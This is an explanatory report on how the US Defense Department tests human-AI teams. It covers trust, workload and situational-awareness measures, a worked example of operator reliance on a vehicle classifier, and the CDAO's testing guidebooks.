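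Some estimates of AI's military benefits use no military performance data. The Mack Institute, at the Wharton business school, matched groups of military jobs with results from civilian studies. For example, it applied the 14% gain found among call centre workers to basic office support, and the 55.8% gain found among programmers to technical roles. This is a reasonable first guess, but a military planner may not discover a bad assumption until the operation has begun, whereas a civilian programmer can often run the code at once to see whether it works.

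*All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the CDAO has set up a GenAI.mil Task Force that works with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. The task force could collect better evidence because its members can watch soldiers use the tools on real work, which laboratory researchers rarely get to do. But its mission is to speed adoption, so it has less reason to look for overconfidence in the tools than for reluctance to use them. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* warned of "a risk of overconfidence" in such systems.

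### The 2022 National Academies study

The lack of attention to users predates the chatbots. AFRL sponsored a National Academies study of what researchers knew about human-AI teams and what they still needed to learn. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the resulting report, found that the development of AI systems "often does not follow HSI [human systems integration] best practices". It also found that developers seldom analysed the setting in which people would use a system, and that there was little research on how teams cope when the AI reaches the limits of its abilities.

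The committee attributed this mostly to AI's history. Developers had been building AI in research laboratories and for products such as cars and consumer apps, where these methods were not common practice. As a result, the military's long experience with cockpits did not automatically carry over to software developed elsewhere.

The committee cited a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The clinics' working conditions caused the problems, which researchers discovered only by visiting. The committee contrasted this system with clinical tools that had succeeded after their developers and users repeatedly exchanged ideas during the design.

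The "often" in the committee's main finding is an expert judgement rather than a measured rate, because the committee did not count the AI programmes that had followed good practice. It made that judgement before the department issued its 2024 manual on testing AI and before most personnel had access to a chatbot, and practice may have improved since. Even so, NIPRGPT and GenAI.mil fit the pattern, since both reached very large numbers of people without any published study of how well those people worked with them.

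Some of the report's technical points also still hold. Machine learning does not fit the usual methods for writing requirements, which assume that software behaves the same way every time, making it fairly easy to check whether the user gets the right information. A model trained on images from one region may do badly in another, and the committee found that the department had no system for periodically checking whether this had happened or for telling operators how well a model suited their current problem. Most research on explaining AI served developers, so it did not help operators much.

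As remedies, the committee proposed routine feedback on usability, including after software updates, and a workforce to maintain AI models much as mechanics maintain aircraft. It also called for a repository in which users and supervisors would record erroneous or unexpected behaviour by any AI system. In 2026, four years later, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill proposed something similar for failures and near misses. The senators may have had the idea independently, but their proposal suggests that the department had not fully acted on the earlier one.

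### From the laboratory to the field

Nothing obliged the department to act on the laboratories' findings. Instruction 5000.95 requires a programme manager to plan for human systems integration, but it doesn't generally require the manager to find out what the laboratories have learned, or to explain a decision to ignore it. If the 711th wing published convincing evidence that operators expect classifiers to indicate when they can't identify something, the manager of a classifier programme could add an "unknown" label, pay for better training or do nothing. A manager who did nothing would face no consequences unless testers caught the problem later.

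Research findings are less likely to be acted on when researchers work apart from buyers. Manning told the Senate that Army research had often run on a "parallel, but disconnected, track" from the offices that write requirements and buy weapons. Promising work then failed to reach those offices, a problem officials call the Valley of Death. Under the Army's recent reforms, each of the new acquisition executives has a designated centre that coordinates research with requirements and purchasing. Manning said that this had "effectively eliminated the operational silos". The remedy is plausible, but he was describing his own service's new reforms and gave no figures on how many findings now reach a fielded system. He was also talking mainly about technology. An office can buy a new sensor, but it can act on a finding about how people misread sensors only by changing something else.

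Pressure from Pentagon leaders might help, but it has limits. GAO reports that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering faces challenges in managing and overseeing the services' technology efforts. A buyer looking for old research may also find it harder to get help. The Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's central repository for research reports, is to keep only 40 of its nearly 200 employees and move to an "AI-first" service, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Makes Cuts, Plans ‘AI-First’ Transformation For R&D Resource Center*. Good AI search could make up for some of the lost staff.

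Time is a harder problem, because a careful study of users can take longer than the system they are using lasts. NIPRGPT lasted about 18 months. GenAI.mil went from offering one company's model to offering models from three companies in under nine months. If researchers recruited soldiers, watched them work with Gemini for a year and then published, they would be describing a version that the soldiers had probably stopped using. Findings about human habits, such as how quickly people stop checking answers that are usually right, should stay useful longer than findings about one model's interface. But someone still has to confirm that they hold for the new tool, and a research project with a fixed end date may have closed by then.

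The systems that researchers study also differ from those the military buys. Asiala and colleagues compared test environments that included Minecraft, the fantasy game Neverwinter Nights and several versions of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked! 2. Games are useful for this work because they are easy to learn, researchers can control the difficulty, and the software can record what every player does.

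Asiala and colleagues organise such environments along three dimensions: how much the team members depend on each other, how sophisticated the AI agents are, and how closely the task resembles real work. The first matters a great deal for the school bus classifier. Its operator receives a label and passes on a report, as if on an assembly line, whereas cooks in a shared kitchen constantly react to one another. Trust could develop quite differently in the two settings, because players can see an AI cook's mistakes at once, while the operator may never learn that the vehicle labelled a troop carrier was a bus.

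Asiala and colleagues describe two questionnaires that measure how much team members depend on each other, and on which different raters largely agreed. They found no comparable measure of how closely an experimental task resembles real work, which remains mostly a matter of judgement. A programme manager could therefore reasonably doubt that a result from a cooking game applies to an air defence crew, and the researcher would have no agreed measure to cite in response.

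Studying the actual product would remove that objection, but the Army now buys some products too quickly for a laboratory to get involved. After drones entered Polish and Romanian airspace in late 2025, an Army team went to the region within days and chose Merops, a truck-mounted system that launches small interceptor drones. The Army obtained 50 for experiments and operational use during an exercise, and Manning said that a regular purchase would follow within the fiscal year. Soldiers used the real system early, which is a clear improvement on a video game. Manning describes live demonstrations and the system's record in Ukraine but mentions no measurements of how well the new crews understood the system.

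The CDAO's Swarm Forge project could bring research and purchasing closer together. The project focuses on human-machine teaming, and the office has invited technology companies to submit proposals, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Researchers who joined at the start could study a system that troops might receive, while its makers could still change it. Whether that happens depends on what the CDAO asks the companies to measure. If it asks only for a working swarm, the ways operators misunderstand the system may not be discovered until it is tested or in use.

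## How trust, workload and understanding are measured

Anyone who asks a company to measure how people work with its system has to specify what to measure. The CDAO's 2024 framework gives testers 13 concepts in three groups: observe and orient, decide, and act. The group names come from the OODA loop, US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making. In it, a person takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses an action and carries it out, then starts again as the situation changes.

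The grouping helps testers find where an error began. The school bus operator held a false belief about the classifier and made a report that was sensible given that belief. The error therefore began before the operator decided or acted, and a better reporting procedure would not have prevented it.

Five of the concepts need the most explanation: mental models, situational awareness, trust and reliance, workload, and function allocation. Mental models and situational awareness matter most while the operator observes and orients. Trust affects the decision to rely on an output. Workload and function allocation affect how well the operator can act, though an overloaded operator will probably observe and decide badly too.

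### Mental models and situational awareness

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to reason about what it will do. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) sets out measures that the Institute for Defense Analyses prepared for the operational test office. It includes mental models among the human capabilities that testers should examine, but warns that testers can only estimate them imperfectly.

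The most direct way to measure an operator's understanding of a system is to show them a series of cases, ask what the system will do with each, and compare the answers with what it does. For the classifier, the cases might be a tank in the open, a tank half hidden by a wall, a civilian lorry and a school bus. An operator who predicts "unknown" for the school bus has the wrong mental model of the classifier, even if the other three predictions are right.

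Asking operators to predict what a system will do reveals only the false beliefs that testers think to look for. A false belief about school buses, for example, will be missed unless a tester includes one in the test set. The questions can also change how operators behave. Someone who has never considered what happens to unlisted vehicles may do so when asked, and then be more careful for the rest of the day. Testers who want to observe normal behaviour should therefore usually run the mission first and ask for predictions afterwards.

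Situational awareness concerns the world at a particular moment. Wojton and colleagues use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which covers perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator with a perfect mental model of the classifier could still have poor situational awareness, for example if a radio call distracted them just as a vehicle crossed the screen.

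In a simulator, testers can freeze the mission without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator where the vehicles are, which of them are hostile and where they will be in two minutes. The simulator has a record of the right answers, so testers can mark the replies objectively.

However, testers can't freeze a live exercise with aircraft in the air, and the questions may test memory as much as awareness. An operator who knows where to look on a map may not remember what was on it once the screen is blank. Testers can avoid this problem by introducing a disturbance, such as the loss of a satellite signal, and timing how long the team takes to notice and adapt. The National Academies committee saw promise in a related method that tracks the people and the machine before, during and after a disturbance in a simulation. But the committee said researchers still had to develop and validate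 methods for judging how well such teams recover.

### Trust and reliance

Testers mostly use questionnaires to measure trust, because it is harder to observe than an error such as a missed vehicle. The Institute for Defense Analyses created one for defence testing, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). It has nine statements and is scored from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more trust. Four statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations." The other five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds."

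Suppose an operator rates the four understanding statements 6, 7, 6 and 7, an average of 6.5, and the five performance statements 6, 5, 6, 6 and 2, an average of 5. The average of all nine is about 5.7, which is fairly high. But the 2 was for the statement about rarely being surprised, so the system has often surprised this operator. Testers who report only the overall average would miss the most useful answer on the form.

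The understanding statements have a more serious weakness, because they measure only how well users think they understand the system. The school bus operator would probably give "I understand the system's limitations" a 7. The operator's false belief would raise the score, and testers might conclude that the training had worked. A TOAST score therefore cannot replace the prediction test.

*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) examined whether TOAST scores match what people do. It analysed data from 294 people recruited online, who sorted boxes in an imaginary factory. Full bullet cartridges had to go to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse. Participants could sort the boxes themselves or leave it to an automated assistant called Helper, which was right 90% of the time for about half of them and 60% of the time for the rest. They completed the questionnaire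 before training, after a round in which they could override each of Helper's decisions, and after a round in which they had to hand over four decisions at a time or make all four themselves.

The scores partly reflected the quality of the system. In the first round, they fell among people with the 60% Helper and stayed about the same among people with the 90% Helper. In the second round, they fell in both groups, although neither Helper had become less accurate. Changing the kind of control users have, or the consequences of a mistake, may therefore change their scores even when the system stays the same. Comparisons between tests are more reliable if users had similar control in both.

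Each block of four decisions in the second round carried a penalty for mistakes, from 1 to 100 points per decision. The share of participants who chose to do the work themselves ranged from 56% to 69%, and generally rose with the penalty. Porter and Fealing found effectively no correlation (−0.03) between participants' final TOAST scores and how strongly their choices changed as the penalty rose.

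This number is weaker evidence against predicting reliance from a questionnaire than it appears. The measure gives the same score to a participant who always used Helper and one who never did, because neither changed their behavior with the penalty. The penalties also came in random order, so, as Porter and Fealing point out, two people who gave up on Helper at the same moment might have risked very different numbers of points by then. Participants earned $1 plus a bonus of up to $1, so the result may not hold for a crew that could attack the wrong vehicle.

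Other trust questionnaires also have problems. A popular one, by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, dates from 2000 and includes statements of distrust as well as trust. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues investigated whether this questionnaire might bias the answers. An Army Research Laboratory report, ARL (2024), shows that scoring trust and distrust separately gives researchers information that a combined score hides. For example, an operator might trust a classifier's labels for tanks but strongly distrust its behaviour in rain, and the two could cancel out in an average. All nine TOAST statements are favourable to the system, so people who tend to agree with any statement will appear more trusting than they are.

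Reliance is behaviour, so testers can measure it directly by counting how often operators accept the system's output, override it or switch the system off. But the count measures reliance only if the operators had a choice. Testers often have good reasons to remove that choice, because test time is expensive and a crew that leaves the system off for half the missions produces half as much data about it. The test plan may therefore require the crew to use it every time.

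If the test plan requires the crew to use the classifier, the records will show 100% use whether or not the crew would have chosen to use it. If the plan only requires the crew to look at each label and leaves them free to reject it, testers can still measure reliance on individual labels, but not whether the crew would have turned the classifier on. A reasonable solution is to schedule separate sessions, some with compulsory use to test the machine and others in which the crew decides whether to use it.

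Even when people are free to reject a system's decision, how often they do so depends on how much effort it takes. Participants in the first round of the Helper experiment accepted a decision by doing nothing. To override it, they had to press the space bar and wait a second before they could see the object. Porter and Fealing added the delay to encourage people to use Helper. A real system could discourage overrides by accident if its reject button were two menus deep, and operators who disliked the system would then seem to rely on it.

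Testers also have to decide how long to wait before measuring. The participants settled into a stable pattern of reliance after an average of about 15 decisions, although 12% never did. They saw their points after every decision, so they could learn quickly how good Helper was. Operators in the field may wait days to find out whether a label was right, or never find out, so 15 labels may not be enough experience for them.

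### Workload

Workload is the share of a person's mental and physical resources that a task takes up. The best-known measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. In the first of the two steps described in NASA's manual, users rate six sources of load on scales from 0 to 100, marked in increments of 5. The question on mental demand, for example, begins "How much mental and perceptual activity was required". Users rate their own performance on a scale that runs from good to poor, so a low number means they thought they did well.

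Users then see every possible pair of the six sources, 15 pairs in all, and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. The number of times a user chooses a source is its weight, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, testers multiply each rating by its weight, add up the results and divide by 15. An operator checking the classifier's labels might give these answers:

| Source of load | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
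| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Own performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 930 |

The overall workload is 930 divided by 15, or 62. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 47, because it gives physical demand the same weight as the other ratings even though the operator was sitting at a screen. Many researchers use the plain average anyway because it doesn't require the 15 comparisons.

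The index is cheap and quick, and it doesn't interrupt the mission. Testers can also collect the ratings afterwards, while the operator watches a recording. In two simulations, one of a helicopter, NASA's researchers found that ratings collected this way lost little information. But NASA acknowledges in its instructions that people interpret workload in individual ways, and that the direction of the performance scale has confused some users. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* by Babaei, Dingler and colleagues reviews wider disputes over how researchers define and measure mental workload.

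The performance rating has the same weakness as TOAST's understanding statements, because it is the operator's own opinion. Suppose the operator in the table later learns about the school bus and changes that rating from 30 to 90. The overall workload score would rise from 62 to 66, although the work was the same.

The score is also hard to interpret on its own. If it falls from 62 to 35 after an operator starts using the classifier, the machine may have taken over tedious work and freed the operator to check doubtful cases, or the operator may have stopped checking. These explanations require opposite responses, and testers can tell them apart only by also looking at accuracy.

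Pilots who fly several missions a day might want a shorter workload form. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed ratings from 716 missions that 20 combat-ready pilots flew in an F/A-18 simulator. Physical demand added very little, and weighting had little effect on how missions ranked. A short version using only mental demand, time pressure and frustration correlated at about 0.83 with the unweighted score from all six scales.

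That figure is partly due to how they calculated it. The three ratings make up half of the full score, so the shorter and full scores would correlate somewhat even if the other three ratings were random. The evidence is good enough to justify dropping physical demand in a simulator, where pilots sit, but not for infantry carrying a targeting tablet up a hill. Mansikka and Virtanen recommend comparing the shorter versions with physiological or performance measures.

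### Function allocation

Function allocation is how tasks are divided between the person and the machine, including who takes over when conditions change. Testers can measure it by running the same mission with different divisions of work, much as Singh compared rules for passing cases to a human expert. They can also record which task moved at each handover, when it moved, and how long the person or machine receiving it took to start.

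If either the person or the machine could do each of six tasks, there are 64 fixed ways to divide the work between them, even without counting handovers during the mission. Testers can try only a few. Crews may also ignore the official division. For example, an operator who is supposed to check each label but clicks "confirm" after half a second is in practice leaving the decision to the machine.

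Wojton and colleagues provide terms for recording such problems. They divide measures into capability (what the team can do at the start of the test), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (the results). Each category applies to the human, the machine and the team. The measures most closely related to function allocation include whether members know their roles, how control shifts between them and how work moves from one to another.

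Wojton and colleagues reserve the word "team" for cases that meet the three conditions for human-machine teaming. In their main example, a drone searches a collapsed building for survivors and alerts a robot on the ground, which pulls them out and carries them to a medic. If all five survivors reach the medic within an hour, the mission has succeeded, but the drone may have sent the robot to the nearest survivor each time rather than the most badly injured. The medic may also have spent 20 minutes correcting the robot's route. With 50 survivors, either problem could lead to deaths. Testers who recorded only the outcome would miss both problems, so Wojton and colleagues want them to measure the interaction too.

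Interaction measures can be hard to interpret, though. Citing earlier research, Wojton and colleagues describe a curve for interventions, in which one team member steps in to change what another is doing. A few interventions correct mistakes and improve results, but too many get in the way. If the medic overrides the robot five times, testers can't tell from the count alone whether the medic should have stepped in more or less often.

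The field has also lacked a common standard. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2020) found no agreed set of benchmark measures for developing human-machine teams. The institute's list draws heavily on Damacharla's work. A year after publishing the list, the institute was still calling for new evaluation methods, in *Topological Modeling of Human-Machine Teams* (Lillard, Wilkins and colleagues, 2022). The CDAO's 13 concepts have since given testers shared terms, but a programme that measures trust with TOAST still can't directly compare its 5.7 with a score from the Jian questionnaire.

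### Why testers combine methods

Suppose logs show operators accepting 90% of the classifier's labels in forest, where it is often wrong. The logs don't record why the operators accepted them. They may trust the classifier too much or be short of time.

A survey of 40 operators might then produce an average trust score of 3 out of 7. This makes excessive trust a less likely explanation if the operators report their views accurately, but they may not. People can be unaware of their own habits, and a junior soldier may hesitate to criticise a system that the commander likes. The survey also covers only the explanations that its designers thought to include.

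Testers could learn more by interviewing a few operators. One might explain that rejecting a label opens a form that takes half a minute to fill in, so everyone accepts doubtful labels when vehicles arrive quickly. One complaint doesn't establish a trend, so the testers could then check the logs to see whether operators accept a larger share of labels when vehicles arrive close together. If they do, the programme needs a faster form, and a course on the dangers of trusting AI would do little to help.

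The department's 2022 Responsible AI strategy, quoted in Mezzacappa (2025), calls for testing that combines real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. Mezzacappa also describes the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which is meant to help the department ensure that AI systems are safe, reliable and trustworthy before fielding them. A confidence measure would be particularly useful alongside the logs, because testers could see whether operators accept low-confidence labels as readily as high-confidence ones.

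### A worked example

The average level of trust or reliance can be misleading, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time in open ground and 60% of the time in forest, and half the cases come from each. An operator working alone is right 80% of the time in both. With the classifier, the operator accepts 90% of its labels in both settings, whether they are right or wrong, and judges the other 10% of cases alone.

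The team's accuracy is the share of labels accepted times the classifier's accuracy, plus the share rejected times the operator's accuracy:

- Open ground: (0.90 × 95%) + (0.10 × 80%) = 85.5% + 8% = 93.5%
- Forest: (0.90 × 60%) + (0.10 × 80%) = 54% + 8% = 62%
- Overall: (93.5% + 62%) ÷ 2 = 77.75%

The operator would have scored higher alone, at 80%. Relying on the classifier raises the score by 13.5 percentage points in open ground but lowers it by 18 in forest. If the operator instead accepts every label in open ground and none in forest, the team scores 95% and 80%, or 87.5% overall.

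| How the operator uses the classifier | Open ground | Forest | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts every label | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Accepts 90% of labels everywhere | 93.5% | 62% | 77.75% |
| Accepts 50% of labels everywhere | 87.5% | 70% | 78.75% |
| Accepts all labels in open ground and none in forest | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

The last two operators in the table both accept half of all labels, but their results differ by almost nine percentage points, so a single reliance rate doesn't distinguish them. To measure calibration, testers have to record reliance under conditions where the system does well separately from reliance under conditions where it does badly.

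The choice of test site also affects the result. If four in five cases were in open ground, the operator who accepts 90% of labels everywhere would score 87.2% (0.8 × 93.5% plus 0.2 × 62%), compared with the 80% an operator achieves alone. The testers would report a success, and the problem would appear when the unit deployed to a forest. With these numbers, accepting 90% of labels everywhere gives better results than working alone whenever more than about 57% of cases are in open ground.

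The calculation assumes that the operator is equally accurate on both kinds of ground, that seeing a wrong label doesn't influence the operator's own judgement, and that judging a case alone takes no extra time. It also treats all errors as equally serious, although mistaking a school bus for a troop carrier is much worse than the reverse in most missions. If the forest also reduced the operator's own accuracy to 60%, there would be nothing to gain from rejecting the labels there. An operator who could spot wrong labels individually would do better than the table suggests.

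In this example, a rule about where to use the classifier would solve most of the problem without changing the software. Such a rule belongs in the plan for using the system. According to DoD's guidebook for developmental testers, early test results should shape that plan.

### Limits of the instruments

Nobody appears to have validated these questionnaires in combat. *Vetting Custom Scales* (Wojton and Lane, 2018) explains that testers who write their own questionnaire need to establish that it measures what it is meant to measure (validity), that it gives consistent results (reliability), and whether its items measure one thing or several (dimensionality). Established questionnaires don't always meet this standard. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a review in the HRI Scale Database by human-robot interaction researchers, notes that the index's original publication reported a test of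 validity but no measure of reliability and no test of how its six items group together.

Mansikka and Virtanen later found that the pilots' answers fell into two groups, one covering mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and the other covering effort and their own performance. This suggests that the overall score combines two different things, at least for fighter pilots in a simulator.

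The settings in which these questionnaires were developed and tested are a bigger problem for military use. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on 16 experiments with laboratory tasks, supervisory control and aircraft simulators. TOAST's early validation included people with military affiliations, but the test of whether it predicts real choices used online workers sorting pictures of bullets. Combat adds fear, exhaustion and an enemy trying to deceive the machine. The questionnaires may still work in combat, but a good result in a simulator is only moderate evidence that they do.

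The people in a test may also differ from the people who will use the system. Testers sometimes call a crew a "golden crew" if it is unusually skilled or has had extra coaching, often from the engineers who built the system. Such a crew might know to ignore the classifier in forest and score 87.5%. An ordinary crew with a one-hour briefing might accept 90% of labels everywhere and score 77.75%. Both results would be accurate, but only the ordinary crew's score would help a commander decide whether to issue the classifier to ordinary units. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing crews at random from the units that will receive the system and giving them only the standard training.

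Updates can make even a well-designed test out of date. Suppose retraining the classifier on more forest images raises its accuracy in forest from 60% to 90% but lowers its accuracy in open ground from 95% to 75%. Its average rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, so a test of the model alone would show an improvement. But operators who had correctly learned to trust it only in open ground would now score 75% in open ground and still score 80% in forest, where they rely on their own judgment. Their average would fall from 87.5% to 77.5%.

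The CDAO advises programmes to ask whether they have feedback loops to refine models and systems as evaluation results come in and missions change. Operators need feedback as well. After an update like this one, testers could repeat the prediction questions with a few crews in an afternoon. They would probably find that the crews still expected the system to behave as it did with the old classifier.

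## How human evaluation connects to technical testing

The CDAO divides the testing of AI-enabled systems into four areas and has published a framework for each: the model itself, systems integration (joining the model to the hardware and software around it), human systems integration, and operational testing. Some problems involve several areas. If a crew still expects a retrained classifier to behave like the old one, that concerns at least the testers who know how the model changed, those who know how it fits into the rest of the equipment, and those who watch the crew at work.

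Suppose the Army wants to put the vehicle classifier in the ground station of an unarmed reconnaissance drone. An operator would watch live video with a label beside each vehicle and send reports to a headquarters.

### One classifier, four areas of testing

The contractor's data scientists usually test the model first. They train it on one set of labelled images, adjust it using a second, and measure its error rates for each type of vehicle on a third, which they did not use in training. In its February 2025 guidebook for developmental testers, the Department of Defense recommends that developers also supply a data card and a model card. The data card records where the images came from, why they were collected and what limitations they have. The model card describes the model's purpose and known shortcomings. The programme manager and government testers receive this evidence, and the testers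 can run their own tests if the contract gives them access.

A model card that listed every label could reveal the school bus problem months before an operator used the system. But a tester would have to notice that "bus" was missing and know that the drone would fly over towns.

The score that developers try to maximise affects the operator too. The guidebook describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only detecting attacks, training will favour a model that almost never misses one but raises many false alarms. Suppose the detector takes a sample every minute and raises the alarm on 1% of clean ones. The unit would get about 14 false alarms a day. Most of its soldiers would probably soon stop reaching for their masks, even though the detection score would still look excellent.

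Next, the contractor's engineers and government developmental testers carry out systems integration. They start with a working ground station and a model that has finished its own tests, then join the two in small steps, since a fault is easier to trace when only one thing has changed. They feed in realistic video and check whether the combined system does its job reliably, resists attack, and works with other components and networks. For example, if a slow connection delays the labels by two seconds, the label for a tank may appear beside the fuel lorry behind it. The operator may then report the two vehicles the wrong way round, even though the model labelled both correctly.

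The engineers record how performance changed at each step. Their results go into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is fit for its purpose. The programme manager and the model's developers both need these results, because the developers may have to retrain the model to suit the equipment.

For human systems integration, human factors specialists and developmental testers bring in operators from ordinary units and give them a prototype, the standard training and a set of realistic tasks. They collect evidence such as answers to prediction questions, reliance logs and workload ratings. This evidence goes to the interface designers and to whoever is writing the concept of employment, the plan for how units will use the system.

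Safety officials also receive some of the evidence from human tests. They must clear the system before service personnel can use it in an operational test, and the Department of Defense tells testers to expect requests for evidence that operators can spot unintended behaviour and stop it promptly. Poor results from the human tests could therefore delay the operational test, even if the model and equipment both work.

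Before the operational test, officials hold a readiness review of the developmental results, the remaining technical risks and the system's certifications. For some large programmes, the developmental test office supplies its own assessment. The Army's operational testers then give the drone to an ordinary crew, with a mission to complete and an opposing force trying to hide its vehicles. They report whether the crew could do the job with the drone. The officials who decide on full production use that report, and so does the operational test office if it oversees the programme.

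In practice, these areas overlap. The CDAO counts any test under realistic mission conditions as operational, however early it is, so a session in which operators label forest video on a half-finished prototype belongs to two areas. The delayed labels belong to at least three, because engineers could speed up the connection, designers could fix each label to its vehicle on the screen, and trainers could warn operators about the delay. The testers who watch an operator misreport the tank may not be able to do any of these things themselves. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concludes that AI testing needs "radically deeper" technical integration among designers, testers and operators than traditional testing does.

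Some designs make the operator part of the technical safeguard. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks whether the model is dependable for the current input and, if it is not, switches to a backup, which can be a simpler system or a person. Engineers might show that the monitor detects every doubtful image within a second, but an operator who is watching four screens and takes eight seconds to respond will be too late for a vehicle that is visible for only five. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers of such systems to check the person's attention, fatigue, response time and bias, along with the monitor and the switch.

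### Why testers cannot try everything

The February guidebook starts from the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The models are opaque and sensitive to small changes in their inputs, have very large numbers of parameters, and depend in complex ways on their training data. This makes it hard to generalise from tested conditions to untested ones.

A test covering ten types of vehicle, eight viewing angles, six kinds of light, five kinds of weather, five distances and four degrees of concealment would have 48,000 combinations. A computer could quickly score the model on that many images, if someone had collected them. An operator who spent a minute on each would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, and would see each combination only once. After the next retraining, the testers would have to decide how much of the test to repeat.

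The department recommends supplementing testing with mathematical proofs of a model's behaviour. These proofs can cover inputs that nobody tested, but they cannot show what an operator believes about the model.

Testers can run only a few trials with people, so the timing of those trials matters. Besides the cost of late repairs, the Department of Defense gives a reason specific to AI for starting early, which is that a system's design and the plan for using it develop together and depend on each other. A classifier that needs a person to check every label requires more staff and a different screen than one that needs a check only when its confidence is low. Testers can often assess the human role before anyone has chosen a model. For the drone, a tester in the next room could type the labels, with deliberate mistakes, while operators work from a mock-up of the screen. If the operators cannot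 keep up with six vehicles a minute, a more accurate classifier will not make that plan work.

The department also lists the interaction between people and the machine among a programme's technical risks. If users with the expected training cannot work with the model as needed, the programme has to redesign the model, even if it performs as intended. Where operators' trust affects results, the plan for using the system has to help them calibrate that trust, so that they learn when to rely on the system. This gets early attention because testers cannot easily add it to a finished plan.

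A successful mission doesn't show why an operator accepted a correct label, so the department wants testers to record why the person and the machine made each decision, using the information available to each at the time.

The department groups the measures it wants into three categories: how the teammates perceive the situation, how they cooperate and hand over control, and whether they have enough resources, including the team's shared attention. Measuring attention would require instruments that track where it goes during a mission. Researchers have studied the first two categories extensively, but the department describes the link between resources and team performance as relatively unstudied.

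### What the recommended actions involve

The guidebook includes a table, drawn from the CDAO's work, with one recommended action for each of the 13 human systems integration concepts. The department intends the actions for a programme's test strategy, which is written long before most of the tests. Eight of the actions are easiest to understand using the drone's classifier as an example.

| Concept | Recommended action | A possible test with the drone |
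| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness of limits | Evaluate what users know about the system's limitations | Ask operators which vehicles the classifier has no label for |
| Usefulness of information | Test whether the information helps users complete their tasks, in both developmental and operational tests | See whether a headquarters can act on the operator's reports |
| Ease of interpretation | Measure understanding in operational tests, during realistic spikes in workload | Send a convoy past the camera while the radio is busy |
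| Explanations | State which definition of "explainable AI" the test uses, and measure the effect on decisions | Compare crews with and without a box showing which part of the image led to the label |
| Emergent behaviour | Pay for unscripted play and follow up any surprises | Let the opposing force try tarpaulins, decoys and smoke |
| Division of tasks | Require the programme to submit it for evaluation in the assurance case | Check the written rule on who reviews doubtful labels |
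| Usability | Test separate parts in developmental tests and the whole system in operational ones | Test the "reject" button first, then the full ground station with map and radio |
| Training quality | Use representative personnel, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews | Test crews that have taken only the standard course |

These actions would improve most test plans, but several are expensive. Unscripted play is a good way to find behaviour nobody expected, though it may use up a day on a test range without producing two comparable trials. For situational awareness, the guidebook recommends measures that go beyond asking operators how aware they feel, but advises programmes not to commit to them unless they will assign adequate resources. A programme manager with little money could therefore follow the guidebook's advice by leaving these measures out.

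The evaluation tools are also incomplete. According to the Department of Defense, the CDAO found no ready-made measures for explanations or emergent behaviour, and several other concepts need new survey scales. None of the 13 actions includes a minimum score, so two programmes could both test operators' knowledge of the classifier's limits, find that half of them thought it could answer "I don't know", and reach opposite decisions about whether to proceed.

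The CDAO also recommends continuing the evaluation after fielding. People often become less engaged in their work as a machine takes over parts of it, so a crew that checked labels carefully in the operational test may check few of them a year later. The team's performance would then have dropped even if the model had not changed. Detecting this drop requires testers, equipment and money at a stage when programmes normally reduce all three.

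### The September 2025 guidebook

A second guidebook from the same office, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers military systems that take physical action on their own, such as uncrewed vehicles. It excludes business systems and decision aids that do not physically act. It therefore doesn't cover the drone's classifier while the software only puts labels on a screen, but it would apply if the drone used those labels to decide which vehicle to follow.

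When a drone flies itself, much of the responsibility for safe behaviour moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. If a drone hits a power line under a pilot's control, investigators can ask what the pilot saw and did. With a self-flying drone, the people who decide which conditions to test take on part of what used to be left to the pilot's judgement.

The guidebook also adds two methods. Cognitive instrumentation records what the software perceived and decided, as well as what the vehicle did. In task-based certification, testers clear a system for particular tasks. Task-based certification could suit human evaluation well, because a crew can learn a rule such as "it may follow vehicles by day" more easily than a general statement about reliability.

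The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures for teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Seven months earlier, the February guidebook had described the metrics as still evolving. Both guidebooks, like the CDAO's 2024 framework, are only guidance.

### What independent operational testing adds

A contractor wants to sell the system, and a programme manager wants to deliver it on time. Both can run honest tests, but they also decide what to test first. Independent operational testers have less to lose from an unwelcome result. They also consider more than the contract requirements, and in the Air Force they focus on tactics and operating concepts, according to the National Academies.

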